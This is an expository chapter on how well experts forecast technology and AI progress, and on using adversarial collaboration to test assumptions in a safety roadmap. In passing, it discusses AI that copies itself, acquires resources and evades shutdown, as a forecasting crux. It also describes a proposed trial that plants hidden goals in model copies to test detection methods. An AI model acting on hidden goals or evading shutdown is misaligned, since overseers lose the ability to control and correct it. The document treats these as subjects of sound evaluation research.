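Success rates for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores a set of forecasts and summarises earlier counts.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
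| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| 18 statements about mental health care | 30 | A predicted event happened, or an event predicted not to happen did not | 72% |
| Technology forecasts collected by Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | The event came within 30% of the forecast period of the predicted year | 38–39% |
| The same collection | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
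| Kott and Perconti's 81 military forecasts | 20–30 | The technology existed by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 says that a technology will arrive in 2020. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the forecast is correct if the technology arrives between 2014 and 2026. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it is correct if the technology arrives at any time up to 2020. An arrival in 2003 would therefore count as a success, although a planner who expected the technology in 2020 would have been badly prepared. In Fye and colleagues' data, expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting dates. This suggests that roadmaps have somewhat better grounds for relying on experts about whether a method will work than about when it will.

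The mental health statements are unusual because half of them predicted that something would not happen. Someone guessing at random would get at least 13 of the 18 right about 5% of the time, so the result is probably better than luck, but not by much.

Kott and Perconti took their 81 forecasts from five publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each forecast technology existed as a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment in any developed country. They could give partial scores, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true, and the average score was 0.76.

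Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made the forecasts look better. They left out statements too vague to judge and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, an omission they call a profound limitation. Other choices made the forecasts look worse, or at least bolder. Where an author had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote it as a flat prediction. They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts' deadline.

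They also report that 81% of the forecasts were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to areas that had advanced and were still attracting research. The 89% figure is the least useful for a feasibility roadmap. By that standard, the 1964 forecast of fusion power would also count as a success, since researchers have made progress on fusion and governments still fund it. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat the accuracy claim for NATO planners as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

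The difference between fields is more informative than the overall average. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright found the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capability and cost were already following steady trends in 1967.

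If that is right, the parts of a roadmap that rest on a long measured trend, such as the price of computing, deserve more trust than the rest. Researchers have no such trend for the share of an AI system's behaviour that they can explain.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest scored comparison of experts and skilled generalists on questions about global dangers. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate, some due to be resolved within two or three years and others as late as 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

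Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's numbers are almost certainly right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

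The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample of their fields. In a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants and readers point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

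By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

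Equal overall scores hide large differences between subjects:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% chance of the result | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
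| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Treating each question as a yes-or-no event gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, so the experts forecast poorly even though they were closer than the superforecasters.

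The four questions are also weaker evidence about the two groups than they seem, because all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, which is the figure we get by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each question and multiplying the four ratios. The evidence is closer to 2 or 4 to 1 if the outcomes amount to a single surprise.

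Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

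The institute had hoped to use the resolved questions to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. Before the results came in, the typical expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the typical superforecaster gave it 1%. The correlations between accuracy on the early questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-term accuracy gave planners no reason to favour either group's long-term forecasts.

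Skill at forecasting the next two years may not help with forecasts for 2100. The 38 questions, many of them about things that did not happen, may also be too few to separate skilled people from lucky ones in a group whose members were all fairly good. The data are consistent with both explanations. In either case, weighting participants by their early scores would give roughly the same long-term risk estimates as weighting them equally, which weakens the case for applying performance weights to distant questions.

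More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%.

### AI contests and panels

The researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contests in forecasting AI test scores, held between 2021 and 2023, had already shown the same error. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true result on MATH fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. A year of feedback seems to have helped experts in AI more than experts in forecasting, though this evidence comes from one series of contests on a few tests.

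The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, to give forecasters feedback more often. Each month, the institute sends the same questions to AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the panel is ongoing, the organisers can repeat a question later and see whose views have changed.

In a survey in November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score AI would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

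A reader pointed out in a comment on that report that the problem set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a single attempt. But the question counts the best score by any model on any set of problems, so lucky results push the answer up. A forecaster who understood this would have predicted a higher score than a typical model would get. The panel was too cautious, though by less than "five years early" suggests.

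In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. When the survey began, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

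The panel's answers about the same measure do not fit together well. If the horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, it doubles about every seven months. But the median expert gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030, and growing from 3.4 to eight hours by the end of that year means doubling only about every three years. The superforecasters' figures, 3.5 hours for December and 2028 for reaching eight hours, imply a milder slowdown, to about 20 months per doubling.

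The median answers to two questions may not match any one panellist's views, and some panellists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. But one question asked for a number of hours and the other for a year, and in the survey by Grace and colleagues a similar change in question format moved the forecast dates by many years.

In 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey, held in mid-2025, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. On this scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved because the superforecasters' average rose more, as one would expect if they were learning from having underestimated AI. However, about three quarters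 of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If so, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Like Sandberg's emulation dates, the 2050 date assumes success, so the two expert medians together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (0.8 × 0.5). The institute had no earlier answers to this question, so it could measure revisions to expected impact but not to the date of AGI.

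### Misjudging the present

Experts can also be wrong about what AI can already do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this after 2030. Testing then suggested that an OpenAI model released in April 2025 had already done it. The experts may have judged the danger of this skill well but been out of date about whether AI had it. Roadmap organisers can easily prevent this kind of mistake by running the test before they ask the question.

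Experts can also overestimate AI when the question is about practical use. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Machine-learning specialists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists 39%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

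The trial was small and covered the tools of early 2025, so its result can't be used to predict the effect of later systems. In 2022 experts underestimated AI's test scores, but in 2025 they overestimated how much time AI would save in familiar work. A roadmap may need both kinds of forecast, for example that AI will soon pass a test of research skill and that it will therefore speed up safety research, and a good record on the first kind does not make an expert reliable on the second.

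### Safety goals without scores

The institute lists the topics of its 38 resolved questions as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, none of which is a method for making AI safe. The contests and surveys described above covered AI's abilities and effects, so they don't show whether experts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about alignment or interpretability.

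Companies have set dated goals for safety research, which are the nearest thing to forecasts. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. The deadline is mid-2027, so the goal has not yet failed, but the team lasted less than a year.

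In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

Neither goal can be scored as a forecast, even after its date passes. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed but gave no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score. It also didn't say which test would settle whether the core problems were solved, so supporters and critics could disagree about the same research in 2027. A company can sensibly set an ambitious goal that it privately gives a 20% chance of success, so a missed goal is weak evidence of overconfidence.

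A roadmap author could turn a goal like "Interpretability will detect most problems" into a question that can be scored: "By the end of 2028, will a published method find at least 90% of the flaws that outside testers have planted in a set of large models, with no more than 5% false alarms?" Several experts, including some who doubt the method, would give probabilities. One question would prove little, but 30 of them over a few years would show whether specialists in a method typically give it twice the chance it deserves. The tournament and LEAP already collect and score forecasts, so they could add these questions with little extra work.

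Experts have repeatedly predicted that AI systems would reach test results later than they did, but nobody has measured the error in their forecasts of safety methods. Until someone does, a roadmap that compares the date of a safety method with the date of a dangerous capability relies on forecasts with very different records. Suppose experts expect a monitoring method by 2029 and the AI system that will need it by 2031. If the system arrives in 2028, the method will be a year late even if it is ready in 2029 as forecast.

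### When to discount enthusiasts

Marking down all forecasts from people who believe in a technology, to correct for self-selected panels, would have improved some of these forecasts and made others worse.

Funders would have been right to discount heavily the date that enthusiasts gave for simulating a human brain. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that it was possible to build a model of a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme that he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced brain maps and shared computing tools, but no such model. In 2014, other neuroscientists had publicly objected that the project's aims were premature.

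In the 2022 tournament, domain experts made bolder forecasts than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology. Applying the same rule and marking down the experts' forecasts would have helped on climate technology but not on AI. On the four AI questions, the experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, and lowering their probabilities would have increased an already large error. On carbon capture, the experts' estimate was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high, so halving the experts' estimate would still have left it 30 times too high.

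The counts by Albright and by Kott and Perconti support the view that information technology beats expectations while physical technology disappoints, but there are exceptions. The 1964 automation panel expected that, by 2000, a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, but no such machine existed in 2000. The Human Brain Project was partly a computing project, but it lacked measurements of the brain that computing could not replace.

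It is better to ask what kind of progress a forecast assumes. AI test scores from 2022 to 2025 continued an already visible trend, which companies were spending heavily to extend. Forecasters who expected the trend to continue came closer than those who expected it to stall. By contrast, brain simulation in 2009 still lacked some of the necessary science, and carbon capture in 2022 needed large plants that someone had to pay for. Enthusiasts for those technologies assumed these obstacles would be overcome on schedule.

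Most safety methods look more like the second group. Interpretability is software, but it has no long record of steady gains on a fixed measure, and companies have less reason to pay for it than for a more capable model. Safety methods also resemble carbon capture in that their main purpose is to prevent harm and their growth depends on someone choosing to pay for them. By this argument, specialists' optimism about a safety method deserves a larger discount than their optimism about AI's capabilities. But the evidence is limited to two climate questions, four closely related AI questions and a few famous disappointments, which people remember better than methods that quietly worked.

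A fixed discount, such as halving every specialist's probability, would therefore be wrong. The roadmap's author can instead ask specialists which measured trend their forecast extends and what still has to happen for it to come true. A reader can check an answer such as "the cost per neuron has fallen steadily for years and needs to fall tenfold more". If the answer is "a better idea about how to find deceptive plans", the probability rests only on the specialist's confidence, and scores from past forecasts about benchmarks do not support it.

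## Adversarial collaboration

Specialists who know a subject equally well sometimes give opposite answers when a roadmap author asks what their forecasts assume. Averaging the answers hides the dispute, and choosing a side means judging something the specialists could not settle. For disputes like this, Saeri and colleagues suggested adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

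### Opponents who design a study together

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, tried the method on a dispute about how people judge probability. Kahneman and Tversky had described a woman called Linda, who sounded like a political activist, and many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that this error, the conjunction effect, disappears when people estimate how many out of 100 people fit each description. He also thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as everybody who was one or the other, and proposed phrases such as "who are" to remove the ambiguity. Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers acted as arbiter.

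The method they recommended runs roughly like this:

1. The opponents agree on the exact claim in dispute and design a study of it together.
2. Before seeing any data, each side names the results that would change its mind. The arbiter keeps the record, so nobody can later remember a different prediction.
3. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
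4. Everyone works to deadlines agreed in advance, because delay breeds discord.
5. The opponents publish one article together, and the arbiter has the casting vote on where.

The three experiments brought the two sides closer together but did not fully resolve their dispute, which continues. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a mixed result from 2021. The Linda question again produced the conjunction effect, with no sign that ambiguous wording was the cause, but a similar question about a man called James did not.

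Mellers and colleagues believed their method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used a similar one. The method's main promoters since then have been the psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who founded a project at the University of Pennsylvania to help scholars resolve disputes. *Keep your enemies close*, a 2022 article they wrote with two colleagues, points out that a researcher working alone can define the key terms in a way that protects a favourite theory, whereas an opponent who helps write the definitions will object. Tetlock has said that the ideal referee has enough power to press both sides to be reasonable, but Clark has mostly had to rely on persuasion.

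Organisers of a Delphi panel usually hope that the answers will converge, but an adversarial collaboration can succeed even if nobody changes their mind, provided it produces a test that both sides accept. According to Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, the method works best on empirical questions and less well on disputes about values or about what counts as evidence. Feasibility assumptions are empirical claims, so they should be good candidates for it.

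Adversarial collaborators do not often change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had completed a collaboration. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The survey left out collaborations that collapsed, so the share of all attempts that changed anyone's mind is probably lower. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said, "People don't change their minds." Outsiders such as roadmap authors may benefit most, because they have no theory to defend and can see which predictions failed.

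### A test of two theories of consciousness

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large adversarial collaboration in *Nature*. Supporters of two theories of consciousness had agreed on predictions for a neutral team to test. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are bound together, and places it mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. Its supporters predicted that areas there would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image appeared and another when it vanished.

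The team used three techniques to record the brain activity of 256 people. It did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back or, in general, the second burst at the front. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct, and neither camp gave up its theory. The experiment settled only that two specific predictions, written down in advance by the people who believed them, had failed.

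In September 2023, after the team had presented its first results but before the article appeared, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions only loosely connected to the theory's central ideas. Other researchers thought the label was unfair.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a different collaboration on consciousness called INTREPID, explains how such a mismatch can arise. The opponents need an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction, but the theories may be meant to explain different things. If a theory doesn't directly address the experiment, its supporters need extra assumptions to derive a prediction, and they then have little confidence in it. The report warns that the opponents can end up compromising on a test of something peripheral.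 A roadmap author can guard against this by asking each side, before the test, how much each possible result would change its belief in the main claim.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Suppose Maya develops a method for finding hidden goals in AI systems, and Leo doubts that it will ever work on the largest ones. They consider a trial on a large existing model that would take a few months. All the figures are invented:

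| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the method will work on the largest systems | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that it passes the trial | 50% | 20% |
| Belief in the method if it passes | 80% | 30% |
| Belief in the method if it fails | 40% | 5% |
| Expected movement | 20 points | 8 points |

Expected movement is the size of each possible change multiplied by its chance, added together. Leo's belief has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5, so his expected movement is 4 + 4 = 8 points. A person's figures are consistent only if the two later beliefs, weighted by their chances, average out to the present one, as Maya's do (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%).

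A dramatic result can be a poor crux if it is unlikely. If Maya sees a 1% chance of a mathematical proof that the method never misses a hidden goal, and would be 95% confident in the method after seeing one, she should expect that question to move her estimate by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The trial would also probably narrow the gap between Maya and Leo, which is now 50 points. The gap would stay at 50 if the method passed and fall to 35 if it failed. Maya puts the odds of a pass at 1 to 1, and Leo puts them at 1 to 4. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 2, or a one-third chance, so the expected gap is 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 35, or 40 points. Each expects their own belief to stay the same on average and the other's to move. By Maya's figures, Leo's average belief after the trial would be 17.5%, and by Leo's figures, Maya's would be 48%.

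Percentage points are a crude measure when one person's estimate is near zero, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but counts as only 0.1 points. One alternative is the formula that the classical model uses to compare two sets of probabilities. It measures how far each later belief departs from the present one, and the result can be expressed as a share of what the person would learn from being told the final outcome. On this scale, the trial provides about 13% of that information for Maya and 14% for Leo, so it is about equally informative to both, even though Leo's estimate moves fewer points.

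### Twenty-two people on AI catastrophe

The main AI example followed the 2022 tournament, in which discussion had barely changed anyone's view of long-term risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million for at least a million years.

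The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The organisers chose people who disagreed but could cooperate, so the gap between the groups is not an estimate of the gap in the field as a whole.

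The sceptics first read essays arguing that AI is a grave risk. Both groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
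|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after GPT-4 was released that spring. Only one clearly cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The project itself therefore explains little of even this small change.

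Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of the opposing case largely matched the opponents' own. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for the risk were theoretical. The concerned group replied that many things would have to go right, that AI was progressing fast, and that nobody knew how to make it reliably safe. A few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

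### What the cruxes explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. Most concerned events before the end of 2030. These are the median answers on a few:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
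| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
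| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

The question in the first row was the best crux for bringing opponents together. Counting both its quick and longer versions, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic (alias Blake) was at 0.2% and the concerned participant (alias Yael) was at 22.9%. Yael would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake would hardly move either way. Their combined chance of a positive finding was 22%, so their expected gap would shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.7. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the question removed about 5% of the disagreement.

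Nearly all of that narrowing would come from testers finding nothing and Yael becoming less worried. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if testers did find the abilities, but they thought this very unlikely.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic gave no weight to whether safety researchers changed theirs. That question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups, because the concerned group would become more worried if the researchers did not change their minds, while the sceptics' views would stay the same. An author looking for a crux should therefore avoid questions that one side's allies get to answer. Six questions were uninformative to the median member of either group, including the one about economic growth, which people often cite when they argue about AI.

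No question could have moved the sceptics much on average. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. For the typical participant, the most informative question had only about 5% (concerned) or 10% (sceptics) of the value of being told the final outcome. Maya and Leo's invented trial does better because it tests the claim they disagree about.

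### Similar forecasts for 2030, different ones for 2100

An observation can help decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both sides give AI a 90% chance of passing a test, a pass is not evidence for either side. People can agree about the next few years and still disagree about what happens afterwards, because their reasons for disagreeing concern a stage that AI has not yet reached.

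The 2023 participants disagreed about many near-term events, but their main difference was about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected delays from the last few difficult tasks, robotics, slow adoption and people reacting to danger.

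A question about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being, gave these medians (which need not add up to 100%):

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups therefore differ much less than their estimates for this century suggest. A planner can treat them as roughly agreeing when deciding whether AI safety matters at all, but not when deciding how soon a safety method must be ready.

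Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics stressed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something so new, and noted that the arrival of humans had been fatal for many other species. Evidence about the next AI model will not settle their disagreement about how much weight theory deserves.

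Two better-known camps ran into a similar problem in 2025. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points of agreement instead.

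The statement, published in the magazine Asterisk, says that AI will probably soon match experts on most existing tests, but may still fail in 2029 at simple jobs such as booking a flight. The collaborators agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on policies, including independent audits and keeping AI away from critical systems. They disagreed about how much test scores reveal about real work, and about whether AI that automates its own research would improve rapidly or stall for lack of real-world experience.

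Opponents can agree and still be wrong. The statement predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but by late 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics with little human help. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Kapoor and Narayanan had said that AI improving itself would make their view more likely to be wrong, and that AI matching people at everything within a decade would show it was wrong. The two camps may therefore now have the early crux that they could not find in 2025.

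The joint statement was not a full adversarial collaboration, because the participants ran no test and had no referee with power over the result. Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft, came closest to being a referee. The participants said they were still working on measures that would distinguish the two futures. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a middle ground is hard to find and note how difficult it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

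### A collaboration for one feasibility assumption

A roadmap author has an easier task than the people who argued about extinction, because a feasibility assumption can often be broken into claims that a laboratory can test within months. Suppose a roadmap assumes that methods for finding hidden goals, which work on small AI models, will also work on large ones. Maya's and Leo's trial could then look like this:

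- **Advocates.** Three researchers who have published such methods, from at least two laboratories.
- **Sceptics.** One former user of the methods, one published critic, and one security specialist who is used to hiding things from inspectors.
- **Referee.** Someone whom both sides accept and who would gain nothing from either result.
- **Test.** The referee makes 20 copies of a large existing model and trains a hidden goal into ten of them. The sceptics choose the goals, and the advocates confirm beforehand that the choices are fair. The advocates then say which copies have a hidden goal, without seeing the referee's key.
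- **Pass mark.** At least 16 of the 20 answers are right.

Someone guessing would pass this test less than 1% of the time, while a method that is right 90% of the time would pass about 96% of the time. A method that is right 70% of the time would pass about one time in four, so a pass would be good evidence but not proof. The 20 copies all come from one model, so the result might not hold for others.

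Each side also writes down in advance the objections it might use to dismiss an unwelcome result. The advocates might say after a failure that the planted goals were unnatural, and the sceptics might say the same after a pass. If either side would make that objection, the result would probably change its view very little, and the two sides should change the goals before spending any money. This step would have been useful in the consciousness dispute, where critics objected afterwards that the test had missed the theory's core.

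The roadmap's author then has to decide which result would change the plan. Suppose the author averages the two sides' estimates that a method will work, and makes it the main safeguard only if the average is above 50%. The average is 35% now, and would be 55% after a pass and 22.5% after a failure. After a pass, the author would make the method the main safeguard and set its next milestone on a newer model. After a failure, the author would remove every date that depends on the method and move money to safeguards that work even if an AI system has hidden goals, such as limits on what it can do without approval. If a pass would raise the average only to 45%, neither result would change the plan, and the author would have no reason to pay for the trial.

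### Objections to the method

If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants in the AI study spent about 1,200 hours in total, not counting moderators' time, and the best crux they found would close about one point of a gap of more than 20. That is little progress for the time spent if the aim was agreement. A roadmap can reduce the work by using six people, one assumption and a test that somebody would eventually have to run anyway. AI may reduce it further. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute among psychologists (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*), though the paper still has 18 authors. For an assumption that affects only a small part of the plan, a few phone calls would be a better use of time.

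*Keep your enemies close* acknowledges that researchers are often reluctant to take part in adversarial collaboration at first, and proposes making it part of peer review. Someone who thinks a safety method is hopeless has even less reason to spend months on it. The AI study paid its participants by the hour, and its sceptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group, so doubters will put in the time if they are asked and paid. A funder could also make part of a large grant conditional on the applicants finding a critic and agreeing on a test. But applicants may choose a mild critic, so the funder or referee should choose the critic.

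Most questions in the AI study resolve in 2030, which is too late for a funder deciding this year. Trials like Maya and Leo's avoid the wait by testing the method, but they cannot do this for claims about systems far beyond current ones. For those claims, the author can commit money in stages, each depending on a test that both sides have accepted.

**People may not know what would move them.** In the AI study, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe after a series of deadly AI accidents at 37% in a ten-minute forecast and 17% in a one-hour forecast. The accidents raised their concern in the first forecast and lowered it in the second, although opinions within the group varied widely. Concerned participants also tended to expect that particular policies would change their views little, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers had started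 paying attention. Stated updates are therefore a rough guide to how people will change their minds. A referee can record them, ask again after the result, and see which participants moved as they had predicted. The next collaboration can then rely more on those participants' figures.

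## Trends, forecasting contests and direct tests

A roadmap author who doubts people's accounts of what would change their minds can rely less on stated opinion by extending a measured trend, consulting forecasters with a public track record, or testing the assumption with an experiment. These methods still involve judgement, but readers can more easily see where.

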